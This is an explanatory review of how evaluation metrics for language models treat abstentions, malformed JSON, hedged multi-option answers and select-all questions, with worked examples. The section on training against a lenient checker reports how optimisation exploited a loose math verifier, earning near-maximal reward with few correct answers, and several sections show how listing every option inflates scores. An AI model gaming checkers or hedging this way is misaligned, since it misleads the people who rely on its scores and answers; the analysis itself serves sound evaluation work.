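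Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of answers can also have the same F-score. On HaluEval, another question-answering test, Llama's F-score was 35.11% with its usual prompt and 35.10% with a prompt that told it to plan before answering, but it answered 59.67% of questions wrongly with the first prompt and 50.33% with the second.

As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. The table compares the two methods on four of the models they tested in 2024. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are points per 100 questions.

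| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o ranks second by F-score but last when wrong answers are penalized, below a model that answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly. Neither ranking suits every purpose. The penalty is more transparent because the evaluator has to state how much a wrong answer counts against a model, although Wei and colleagues admit that the choice of this value, p, is somewhat arbitrary.

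Both methods need a rule for garbled responses. SimpleQA grades a response as "not attempted" if it neither contains nor contradicts the correct answer, which would cover many nonsensical responses. Siddiqui and colleagues changed the grading instructions so that nonsensical responses, off-topic responses and those that merely repeat the question count as incorrect. This change would lower the F-score from 0.741 to 0.63 for a model with the same counts as model B. Their rule seems better, because the F-score penalizes missing answers less than wrong ones in order to reward abstention, and a garbled response is not an abstention.

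### When a broken list becomes an empty one

In an extraction task, a model lists certain things in a text, such as every person and company in a news story. An entry that is also on the correct list is a true positive, and any other entry is a false positive. An item on the correct list that the model leaves out is a false negative. Models usually return the list in JSON, a format for structured data in which one missing bracket can make the whole list unreadable.

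Many evaluators replace an unreadable list with an empty one. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) does this even when the only fault is an extra column or additional text. An empty list has no false positives, so recall falls but precision does not. A model can therefore have high precision because few of its outputs were readable.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) has the clearest measurements. Jourlin tested six models on 500 samples, asking them to name the relation between two things in a document, such as a person and a place of birth. Malformed JSON counted as an empty list.

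| Model | Unparsed samples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.0% | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 33.2% | 0.823 | 0.550 | 0.659 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning+ | 0.0% | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Phi-4 | 0.0% | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 80.8% | 0.917 | 0.176 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 98.0% | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.039 |

These scores match 2c/(n + v). GPT-OSS gave readable output on 66.8% of the samples and was right on 55.0%, so its F1 is 1.10/1.668, or 0.659. It ranks second, ahead of both Phi-4 models, although each of them found more of the correct relations. If the unreadable outputs had counted as wrong relations instead of missing ones, GPT-OSS would have scored 0.550 and come fourth.

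Gemma-4's perfect precision comes from just 10 readable samples. The same model reached an F1 of 0.702 in Jourlin's full system. Besides better prompts, that system used constrained decoding, which prevents malformed JSON, and accepted synonyms for the correct relation, so Jourlin goes too far in attributing the whole gain to the prompts. Because 98% of the original outputs were unreadable, the original score is almost no evidence of how well Gemma-4 recognises relations.

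A broken list can be scored on its complete entries instead of being counted as empty. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* when lists stopped too early. They trained nine language models to find medical terms in case reports and sort them into more than 100 categories. For comparison, they also trained two versions of BERT, an older kind of model that labels the words of a text directly and so has no list to cut off.

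With a limit of 900 output tokens, the eight larger language models had F1 scores of 0.817 to 0.830, below the two versions of BERT (0.836 and 0.841). With a limit of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, they scored 0.882 to 0.914, above both. Precision hardly changed, because cutting a list short mainly adds false negatives.

The share of truncated responses understates the effect of truncation. Responses for about a fifth of the 433 sentences reached the 900-token limit, but those sentences contained about half of the medical terms. At that limit, the larger models found 57% to 59% of the terms in truncated responses and 91% to 94% in the rest. Han and colleagues note that sentences with many terms may also be harder. But the same trained models improved when only the token limit changed, so truncation caused much of the loss.

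Forcing models to produce valid output doesn't always raise F1. Before the task-specific training, the best of the nine models had an F1 of 0.337. When Han and colleagues used constrained decoding to force valid JSON, F1 changed by between −0.014 and +0.008 for the seven models that do not write out their reasoning first, because their errors were mostly in which items they listed.

Format errors can also lower F1 more than an empty list would. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), one format required models to give the exact character positions of each name in the text. F1 rose sharply when the scorer ignored those positions, because models often named the right thing but miscounted the characters. When the positions are scored, each miscounted entry is a false positive, and the correct entry it should have matched is a false negative. An unreadable list would have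 added only the false negatives.

Some evaluators consider F1 too lenient on broken output and add a second measure. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, average F1 with a score for whole documents:

document score = share completely correct × (1 − share that failed)

They tried several weights for the document score. At weights below 40%, models that returned ordinary formatted text instead of JSON still ranked in the middle of the table. The document score penalises failures twice, because a failed document also counts as not completely correct. A model with 60% of documents correct and 20% failed gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The double penalty may suit a business that needs every document in a usable form, but it makes the combined score harder to interpret than F1 with a separate failure rate.

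Repairing the output or preventing the error is worth trying before choosing any penalty. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, only 34.2% of MiniMax-M3's responses on one task were readable JSON. A simple text search found exactly one verdict in every response, and 70.1% of the verdicts were correct. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) describes a competition in which malformed JSON crashed the official scoring program. Clearer instructions and consistently formatted examples cut the failure rate from 16% to 2%.

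### When an empty list is the right answer

Some texts contain nothing to extract, so the correct list is empty. If the evaluator pools the counts over all texts, correctly returning an empty list doesn't change F1. Many benchmarks instead calculate F1 for each text and take the mean, but F1 is 0/0 for any text where the model's list and the correct list are both empty.

When the reference answer and the model's answer are both empty, a common solution is to set F1 to 1. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) does so for empty table cells, and *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025) does so for questions that the given article does not answer. This is sensible when the model really reported that it found nothing. But if the code turns broken JSON into an empty list before scoring, the broken output also gets a perfect score.

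Suppose 40 of 100 sentences contain no names. The table compares a perfect model with one whose output is always broken.

| F1 when both lists are empty | Perfect model | Model with only broken output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Left out of the average | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Setting the value to 0 is wrong because even a perfect model cannot score above 0.60. Leaving these sentences out looks better in the table, but a model that invents a name in one of the 40 sentences gets an F1 of 0 for that sentence, while a model that correctly returns an empty list gets no credit.

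Published rules do not always cover this case. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts every correct name as missed when an output is unreadable, and counts a sentence without names as correct if the model predicts an empty set. It does not specify how to score an unreadable output for a sentence without names. That choice cannot affect the paper's F1, which pools the counts, but it could affect the share of sentences with errors. The effect would be small, because between 1.4% and 5.4% of the outputs were invalid JSON.

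Malformed outputs may even be concentrated on texts with nothing to extract. In all but one of the formatting errors in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026), the model returned an empty list inside another list instead of a plain empty list. The meaning was clear, and the evaluators corrected these outputs with a find-and-replace. Giving every malformed output an F1 of 0 would have penalised the model for correctly finding nothing.

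Forms with blank fields create a similar problem. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark on business documents, a field that the model omits counts as blank, and a correct blank earns credit. If the code replaced a failed output with an empty record, the output would score 0.60 on a form where 12 of the 20 fields should be blank. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), which uses the same scorer on harder documents, avoids this by scoring failed and empty runs as zero.

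The safest approach is to try to repair an unreadable output and, if that fails, mark it as failed and give it an F1 of 0, even if the correct list is empty. A valid empty list can still earn full credit in that case. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* follows this approach on a task where models select facts from a list and reports the rate of invalid outputs next to every score.

Separate scores can also show where a model's F1 comes from. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports one F1 for texts whose correct answer is empty and another for the rest. In the example with 100 sentences, if broken lists were treated as empty, the model with only broken output would score 1.00 on the first group and 0.00 on the second. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026), which extracts measurements from chemistry papers, reports a main F1 that counts everything the system failed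 to extract as missed, and a second F1 that covers only the cases where the system extracted something. The second score helps judge the quality of the extracted data, but only the first reflects how much of the data the system found.

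## When one answer is wanted and the model gives several

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for one option and a model responds "B, though it could be C". The response is complete and readable, but a parser could count it as one prediction, two or none. The table shows how much credit it gets under six rules, where s is the number of options the model names.

| Rule | B is correct | C is correct | A or D is correct |
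|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject conflicting answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit of 1/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Most people would probably take the response to mean B, with some doubt. First match also gives B, but only because B comes first. If the model had written "It could be C, but I would say B", only last match would have given B.

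Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It names only the correct option on 60, only a wrong option on 20, and two options on the other 20. The correct option is one of the two in 16 of those last 20, and it comes first in 10 of the 16.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Any match | 76.0% |
| Reject conflicting answers and drop them (valid-only) | 75.0% |
| Mean set F1 | 70.7% |
| First match | 70.0% |
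| Micro-F1, counting every named option | 69.1% |
| Partial credit of 1/s | 68.0% |
| Last match | 66.0% |
| Reject conflicting answers and count them as wrong (all-items) | 60.0% |

Micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy, because the 100 questions now have 120 predictions. The highest and lowest scores differ by 16 points because the model named the correct option along with another one on 16% of the questions. If it had done so on only 1%, the choice of scoring rule would change the score by at most one point.

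There are few good measurements of how often models give several answers when one is wanted. The hand check in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* implies about three multi-answer outputs in 500 responses, or 0.6%. This estimate is based only on the study's few parse failures, so it leaves out every multi-answer output that the parser could read.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) lists a "Hedged" rate for 13 models, from 0.7% for o3 to 66.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. This rate is 100% minus the share of questions attempted, so it includes "I don't know" as well as lists of guesses. An evaluator who wants the rate of multiple answers alone could search each final answer for more than one valid label and read the matches.

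### Corrections and hedges

A response can name two options because the model corrects itself, as in "The answer is B. Wait, the question asks for the exception, so the answer is C." The model's answer here is clearly C. "B, though it could be C" is a hedge, because the doubt is never resolved.

No rule based only on position handles both corrections and hedges. Taking the last match gets the correction right and the hedge wrong, while taking the first match does the opposite. Rejecting every response with conflicting labels would discard the corrected answer, even though it is the model's final answer.

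Checking for conflicting answers is safer after separating the reasoning from the final answer. Reasoning models usually mark where their chain of thought ends, so software can remove it. For other models, the prompt can specify a line that begins "Final answer:", and the parser can read only the last such line. If that line contains only "C", any earlier mention of B was part of the reasoning. If it contains "B or C", the model has not given a single answer.

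The parser in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* chooses between conflicting answers based on their format. If a response contains several boxed answers, the parser takes the last one. If there is no box or other marker, it takes the first valid number in the last few lines. For a response that ends with 41 and then 42, the parser would therefore take 42 if both were boxed and 41 if both were in plain text.

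The test for a valid number causes a more serious problem. On division questions, the parser's written rules accept a number only if it is close to the true result. If the last line reads "40, 41 or 42" and the correct answer is 41, the parser skips 40 and returns 41, which has the same effect as any-match scoring. A wrong quotient can also never count as a prediction, and because the study drops unparseable responses, every remaining division answer would be correct. A parser can check that an answer is a number, but it should not use the correct answer to choose between candidates.

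### How much a list should earn

Researchers have studied partial credit for lists in work on classifiers that return a set of classes when they are uncertain. In the framework of Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, a set of s classes earns g(s) if it contains the correct class and 0 if it does not. One of the s classes is correct, so precision is 1/s. Recall is 1, because there is only one correct class to find. F1 is therefore:

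F1 = 2 × (1/s) × 1 / (1/s + 1) = 2 / (1 + s)

Other functions set a different price for each extra class. A common family is:

g(s) = δ/s − γ/s²

The function u65 sets δ = 1.6 and γ = 0.6, and gives 0.65 to a set of two classes that contains the correct one. The function u80 sets δ = 2.2 and γ = 1.2, and gives the same set 0.80. F1 always falls between the two. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) notes this but swaps the two formulas.

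If a model picks s distinct options at random from a four-option question, its list contains the correct one with probability s/4, so its expected score under these rules is g(s) × s/4.

| Rule | One option | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| u65 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.363 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| u80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
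| Any match | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When a model is guessing on a four-option question, listing every option instead of one raises its expected F1 from 0.25 to 0.40. On a ten-option question, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.18. If any match earns full credit, a model that always lists every option gets a perfect score. The third rule gives a correct answer 1/s credit, where s is the number of answers listed, and it is the only one of the three that gives no advantage to longer lists.

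A model that does know something can also gain from listing. Suppose its list has s options with a total probability P of containing the correct one, so its expected F1 is 2P/(1 + s). Adding an option with probability q of being correct raises the expected score if:

2(P + q) / (2 + s) > 2P / (1 + s)

This simplifies to:

q > P / (1 + s)

The right-hand side is half the current expected F1. The same threshold applies to SimpleQA's F-score, F, which a guess raises in expectation if its chance of being correct is above F/2. If a model gives B a 60% chance and C a 30% chance, naming B alone and naming both have the same expected F1 of 0.60. If C had a 35% chance, naming both would have a higher expected F1.

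Under 1/s, adding an option raises the expected score only if that option is more probable than the average option already on the list, which is impossible if the model lists its options from most to least probable. Mortier and colleagues consider this a serious defect. In their example, ten of 100 classes each have a 10% chance of being correct. The sensible output is a list of all ten, but it has an expected score of 0.10 under 1/s, the same as naming any one of them. They call 1/s pointless as a target for a classifier meant to return sets, since a single answer always does at least as well.

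On a test that asks for one answer, however, this property is an advantage, because the evaluator doesn't want longer lists. A score of 1/s gives some credit for a hedge without making hedging a better strategy than choosing one answer.

### The doctor who guesses

The main argument for giving lists more than 1/s comes from Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, and Corani and Antonucci retell it. Two doctors have to diagnose patients as healthy or diseased, and neither can tell which they are. One guesses at random, and the other always names both possibilities. The hospital earns money in proportion to 1/s, so each doctor brings in an average of 0.5 units per visit. But the guesser brings in either 1 or 0, while the cautious doctor always brings in 0.5. A manager who dislikes risk should prefer the cautious doctor, so naming both possibilities should score higher than guessing at random.

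The argument is weaker for a long test than for a single visit. Over 1,000 visits, the guesser would earn about 500 units, with a standard deviation of 16, or about 3% of the total. A manager who cared only about total income would have little reason to prefer one doctor over the other. Naming both possibilities also doesn't help the patient, who already knew the answer was one or the other.

A better reason to reward caution is that a wrong answer can do harm, while a short list can still be useful. If a doctor narrows 50 diseases down to three, colleagues know what to test for. The same list from a program that chooses medication automatically might be useless. The credit for a list should therefore depend on how it will be used. Corani and Antonucci say that in real applications, the function that sets this credit should come from a discussion with the decision maker.

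Their own experiments show how much the choice of score can matter. One of their classifiers returned a set of classes instead of a single class for about 1% of items. Those sets had two classes on average and contained the correct one 95% of the time. A version that always had to choose one class was right on only 47% of the same items. The sets would score about 0.48 with 1/s, almost the same as the forced choices, but about 0.63 with F1 and 0.76 with u80. These figures are approximate because they average over 40 data sets. Many of these have only two classes, so a set of two rules nothing out.

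The theory also assumes that a classifier chooses its sets to suit the scoring rule. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, still use functions of the same family, and note that the best set always consists of the most probable classes. Such a set is therefore at least as likely to contain the correct class as the best single answer is to be correct. A language model that was asked for one answer and wrote "B or C" has not necessarily chosen those options this way. If evaluators want lists, they should ask for them and state how much each extra option lowers the score.

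### What graders do with guesses

SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, and a language model grades the responses. Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the original grading instructions by having the grader mark each response ten times, then reading the responses whose marks varied most. The problems they found included hedges and soft refusals.

Their new instructions allow a response to mention several candidates if it eventually gives one as its final answer, which the grader then judges. A response that never gives a single final answer counts as not attempted. The instructions illustrate this with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

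| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Gives Malia and Sasha, but says it is unsure | Correct |
| Suggests that a child may be called James, and advises checking | Incorrect |
| Lists Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect |
| Offers three possible pairs of names, including the right one, without choosing | Not attempted |

Under this rule, "B, though it could be C" should count as B, and "B or C" should count as not attempted. The rule also handles corrections, because it depends on which answer the model settles on, not where that answer appears. Haas and colleagues say the aim is to stop models from benefiting by listing several guesses.

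The rule achieves this, but it treats a list of three wrong guesses the same as "I don't know". An unsure model therefore loses nothing by listing false possibilities instead of admitting it doesn't know, although the list could mislead a user. Haas and colleagues also changed the grading of numerical answers at the same time, so how much the rule itself changed the scores is unclear.

Instructions can greatly affect how accurately a small model grades answers. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges of whether an answer was correct. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient and give partial credit, its accuracy as a judge fell by 10.2 points, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The best judges' accuracy changed by about half a point or less, but even among the top three, 60% to 65% of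 mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer. The study didn't test hedged answers separately, though a judge that tends to accept wrong answers could easily credit a list that merely includes the right one.

### Training against a lenient checker

A checker that accepts too much does more damage when developers use it to train a model than to evaluate one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, and the model learns to produce more of whatever the program accepts. If the program accepts any response that contains the correct answer, training would reward the model for listing every option.

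Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers on responses designed to fool them. The loosest mathematics checker accepted the first number it found and ignored contradictory final answers. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses, often because the correct number appeared before a different final answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory final answers made no further difference, probably because the marker requirement had already dealt with those cases. Stricter comparison of numbers then cut the count to 0.

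Ray also tested Math-Verify, the Hugging Face tool. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. Those 10 were the entire "partial answer" group. They gave the correct value in ordinary prose without marking it as final, and many evaluators would accept them. Despite the group's name, none of them listed several answers. The result is evidence that Math-Verify is more lenient about format than Ray's strict checker, but not that it rewards lists of guesses.

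Two simple search methods were then used to find response templates that would earn as much reward as possible from the mathematics checkers. One kept and altered the templates that scored well, and the other used a basic form of reinforcement learning to choose among templates.

| Method | Checker | Average reward | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | Loose | 0.967 | 0.154 |
| Template search | Strict | 0.762 | 0.762 |
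| Reinforcement learning | Loose | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Reinforcement learning | Strict | 0.906 | 0.906 |

With the loose checker, reward rose close to its maximum while few responses were correct. Reward matched correctness perfectly in the other two rows, but this is less informative because the strict checker itself decided which responses were correct.

These tests were small and synthetic. Ray used simple arithmetic questions, deliberately put most of the faults into the checkers, and did not train a language model. The results show that optimisation can exploit a lenient checker when the exploit is among the available templates. They do not show how quickly a real model would learn to exploit one by listing answers.

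### Exam rules that allow more than one answer

Some school exams let students rule out options, abstain or try again. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied rules like these to 31 language models, using 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, the school science test ARC and the graduate-level test SuperGPQA. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each rule's ranking of the models on ARC and the ranking by ordinary accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

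| Rule | How it gives points | Agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, reworded prompt | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |
| Stated confidence | Higher confidence brings larger gains and losses | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1/(n − 1) if wrong | 0.94 |
| Probabilities | More for a higher probability on the right option | 0.86 |
| Repeated tries | Less for each extra try | 0.86 |
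| Elimination | Share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one is | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | As above, but ruling out the right option costs points | 0.80 |

Negative marking and stated confidence changed the ranking no more than rewording the prompt did. This makes sense for negative marking, because the penalty gives a blind guess among n options an expected score of zero. A model with any useful knowledge should therefore always answer rather than abstain.

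Elimination is another way of giving a list, because the options the model leaves form its answer. On a four-option question, leaving s options earns (4 − s)/3 if the correct one is among them. A model with no knowledge has an expected score of 0.25 from leaving one option, 0.33 from leaving two, 0.25 from leaving three and 0 from leaving all four, so it does best by leaving two. The version with a penalty removes this advantage, since blind elimination has an expected score of zero however many options remain.

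Ranks sometimes changed a lot under elimination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on ARC by accuracy, with 98.1%, but came 18th under elimination, with a score of 0.904. It could have matched its accuracy by ruling out every option except the answer it would normally choose. The drop is therefore evidence of how it handled the elimination task, rather than evidence that it knew less science.

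Some models ranked much higher on SuperGPQA when they were allowed repeated tries. GPT-4.1 rose from 17th by accuracy (39.4%) to 4th with repeated tries (0.805), and GPT-5.2 rose from 18th to 3rd. The repeated-tries scores are not comparable with accuracy, because a model that tries the options in random order until it finds the right one would average 0.5. Three models ran out of time and have no repeated-tries score.

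Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.291 on SuperGPQA with repeated tries is harder to explain, because it is below the model's ordinary accuracy of 0.364. A correct first try earns full marks and later tries can only add to the total, so the model's first answers must have been worse in this setting or the software must have failed to read some of them.

All of these comparisons use new responses to new prompts rather than re-scoring existing responses. Some of the movement therefore reflects how well each model followed unfamiliar instructions, and the study ran each test only once. ARC is also so easy for these models that tiny score differences decide many of the rankings. With repeated tries, the models ranked 6th to 19th were only 0.7 points apart.

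*Check The Scoreboard* argues that the alternative rules are useful because they measure other abilities, such as correcting a mistake. Its best evidence is a comparison with LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the responses they prefer. For a group of GPT and open-weight models, the Arena ranking correlated at 0.86 with repeated tries on ARC and at 0.79 with accuracy. The difference is modest, and the extra tries can require far more input. On SuperGPQA, the median number of input tokens rose from about 1,600 to 45,700.

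Scoring rules that reward spreading credit over several options can also make a weak model look better than it is. Command R7B ranked last on SuperGPQA by accuracy (15.3%) but 12th when models assigned probabilities to the options (a score of 0.529). It may have spread its probabilities almost evenly. An even spread over ten options would earn 0.55 under a common version of this score.

Malformed output may explain some of the most extreme results. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on ARC by ordinary accuracy, 0.142 under elimination and 0 when it had to assign probabilities. Even equal probabilities would earn something, so a model that usually picks the right answer would be very unlikely to score 0 if its probabilities were readable. The software probably could not read most of them. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes the low elimination score to a reluctance to rule out options, but unreadable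 output may have lowered that score too.

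## Questions with several correct answers or free-text answers

A list of options is a hedge when only one option is correct, but it is the right kind of response to a question that says "select all that apply". To score it, an evaluator compares the set of options the model chose with the set of correct ones. Exact set match gives 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Jaccard overlap and set F1 give partial credit:

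Jaccard = options in both sets / options in either set

set F1 = 2 × options in both sets / (options chosen + correct options)

Suppose a question has five options, A to E, and the correct ones are A, C and D.

| Response | Exact match | Jaccard | Set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A, C, D, E | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

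Exact match doesn't measure partial knowledge, because it gives a response with only some of the correct options and no wrong ones the same score as a response with nothing right. *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026) reports set-match accuracy, a form of exact match, alongside F1 for small models on questions about Panasonic technical documents. Training on such questions raised the models' set-match accuracy from 28.5% to 42.0% and their F1 from 46.6% to 63.5%.

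Jaccard and F1 have the opposite weakness, because both give a higher score for choosing every option than for choosing only A. As with hedged answers, adding a second option to A raises the expected F1 if that option's chance of being correct is above half the current score, which is 25% here. For Jaccard the threshold is 20%. Two of the four remaining options are correct, so even a random guess has a 50% chance of being correct and raises the expected score on both metrics.

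On a single question, Jaccard and F1 always rank responses in the same order, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. But their averages over several questions can rank models differently. For example, a model with Jaccard scores of 1 and 0 on two questions has a higher average Jaccard score than a model with 0.45 on both (0.50 against 0.45), but a lower average F1 (0.50 against 0.62).

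### Stricter partial credit

In *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on select-all questions about microscope images. If two of four options are correct, F1 is 0.67 both for choosing all four and for choosing just one correct option. They object to this because they argue that a false finding is worse than a missed one in a laboratory.

They compare two stricter rules. The first gives the share of correct options found, but gives 0 if the response includes any wrong option. The second is their own, SIP-F1 (strict imperfection penalty F1). A perfect response scores 1. For any other response, each wrong option counts six times, and the result is multiplied by 0.6:

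SIP-F1 = 0.6 × 2TP / (TP + 6FP + number of correct options)

TP is the number of correct options chosen and FP the number of wrong ones. On the five-option question, the rules give these scores:

| Response | Set F1 | Share found, 0 if any wrong | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| A, C, D, E | 0.86 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All five | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |

Under both stricter rules, when A is certain to be correct, adding a second option raises the expected score only if that option has more than a 50% chance of being correct. A blind guess therefore no longer helps on this question.

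Xiao and colleagues say they chose the numbers 0.6 and 6 so that any response with a wrong option scores below one that gives a single correct option and nothing else. This is true when two options are correct. With three, the response A, C, D, E ties with A alone, as the table shows. With four, a response with all four and one wrong option scores 0.34, against 0.24 for a single correct option. To guarantee the intended ordering when c options are correct, the weight on each wrong option would have to be more than c(c − 1), which is 12 when c is 4. This ordering is not obviously desirable, since finding all four correct options takes more knowledge than finding one.

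Some of the published scores cannot come from the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 has an exact-match score of 0.793, and every imperfect response earns less than 0.6, so its average SIP-F1 must be below 0.793 + 0.207 × 0.6, or 0.917. Xiao and colleagues report 0.936. They report 0.908 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also above its limit of 0.894. This could happen if the exact-match and SIP-F1 columns cover different responses, for example if only one includes unreadable outputs. Qwen3.5-Plus leads by exact match and Claude Opus 4.7 by SIP-F1, but this change in ranking is weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

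### How many options models choose

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) consists of 1,604 select-all questions drawn from reading passages, news, biotechnology events, toxic text, biomedical papers and European law. Every question has at least two correct options, and the average is 3.55. Besides the usual scores, the study measures how often a model chooses the right number of options, and the average difference between the number it chooses and the correct number. A negative difference means the model chooses too few.

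The table shows four of the 27 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and a group of paid online workers without expert knowledge. All figures are percentages except in the last column.

| | Exact match | Jaccard | Precision | Recall | Right number chosen | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 46.1 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 45.5 | −0.04 |
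| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.5 | 70.7 | 84.6 | 78.8 | 48.0 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9 | 55.6 | 89.6 | 60.6 | 22.1 | −1.12 |
| Online workers | 17.9 | 45.0 | 60.6 | 54.4 | 34.1 | −0.60 |

o3 had the best exact-match score, but GPT-4.1 had the best Jaccard score. Llama 3.1 70B and the online workers tie on exact match for quite different reasons. Llama rarely chose a wrong option but left out many correct ones, while the workers made both kinds of mistake.

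GPT-4.1 chose the right number of options less than half the time, even though its average difference from that number was only −0.04, because its responses with too many options cancelled out those with too few. The share of responses with the right number of options is therefore a more useful measure than the average difference. The highest share was Claude 3 Sonnet's 48.0%.

When o3 chose the right number of options, it had the right set about 91% of the time (41.8/46.1). This does not prove that counting is the main difficulty, because a model that knows all the answers also gets the number right. A better test is to tell models how many options are correct. For three models, this raised average exact match from 33.0% to 54.0%. Any test-taker would get part of this gain, because the hint rules out most combinations. For example, a question with six options has 57 possible answers if at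 least two options are correct, but only 15 if exactly two are.

Xu and colleagues also turned each question into several single-answer questions, each with one correct option and all the wrong ones. The same three models got every part right on 45.5% of the original questions. Exact match therefore understates how many correct options models recognise. Asking the models to consider each option in turn lowered exact match to 30.5%, and they chose even fewer options.

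### Reading a set of options from a response

Answers are harder to extract when a question has several correct options. In one example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o ends with "Correct answer is A. Wheat, C. Grain." An extractor built for single answers might return only A, lowering exact match from 1 to 0 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. Taking every letter in the response would include wrong options, because the model also discusses the ones it rejects.

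Xu and colleagues therefore asked for the letters in JSON. If a response contained several JSON answers, they combined the letters from all of them. This could penalise a model for correcting itself. A model that first gives A and B, then changes its answer to A and C, would be scored on A, B and C. Scoring only the last list would avoid this problem.

For the seven smallest models, more than 5% of responses had no readable JSON, so the study instead took every option letter whose probability as the first token was above a threshold. It chose the threshold that gave the best Jaccard score on 100 questions. The models could not reason before answering. This method probably understates their ability. Phi-3 7B had an exact match of 3.0% with this method, but 25.5% when it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each option.

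A third method, Choice Funnel, raised this to 29.3%. It selects the most probable option, removes it from the list and prompts the model again, with "None of the above" as an extra option after the first round. It stops when the model picks that option or when a probability threshold is reached. With Choice Funnel, Phi-3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B (17.9%), even though Llama reasoned before answering in JSON. The ranking of small and large models in this study therefore depends heavily on how the answers were collected.

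Even Jaccard scores need a baseline. Choosing every option would give an average Jaccard score of about 37% on the five sources with a fixed number of options. With the probability threshold, Phi-3 7B scored 34.6% on the whole test and Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 29.7%, so both might have scored higher by selecting every option.

### When the instructions conflict

A model may choose too few options because the prompt is unclear. In SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the general instructions tell models to select the correct "answers", but the wording of some questions suggests that only one is correct. On the 927 questions with several correct options, the eight models with readable output chose only one option at a median rate of 26.2%. SecEval uses exact set match, so each of these responses scored 0 even if the chosen option was correct.

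The audit attributes the single choices to the conflicting wording, but it did not rerun the questions with only the wording changed. Some may instead come from a general tendency to choose too few options. Models in *SATA-BENCH* did this even though their instructions said at least two options were correct.

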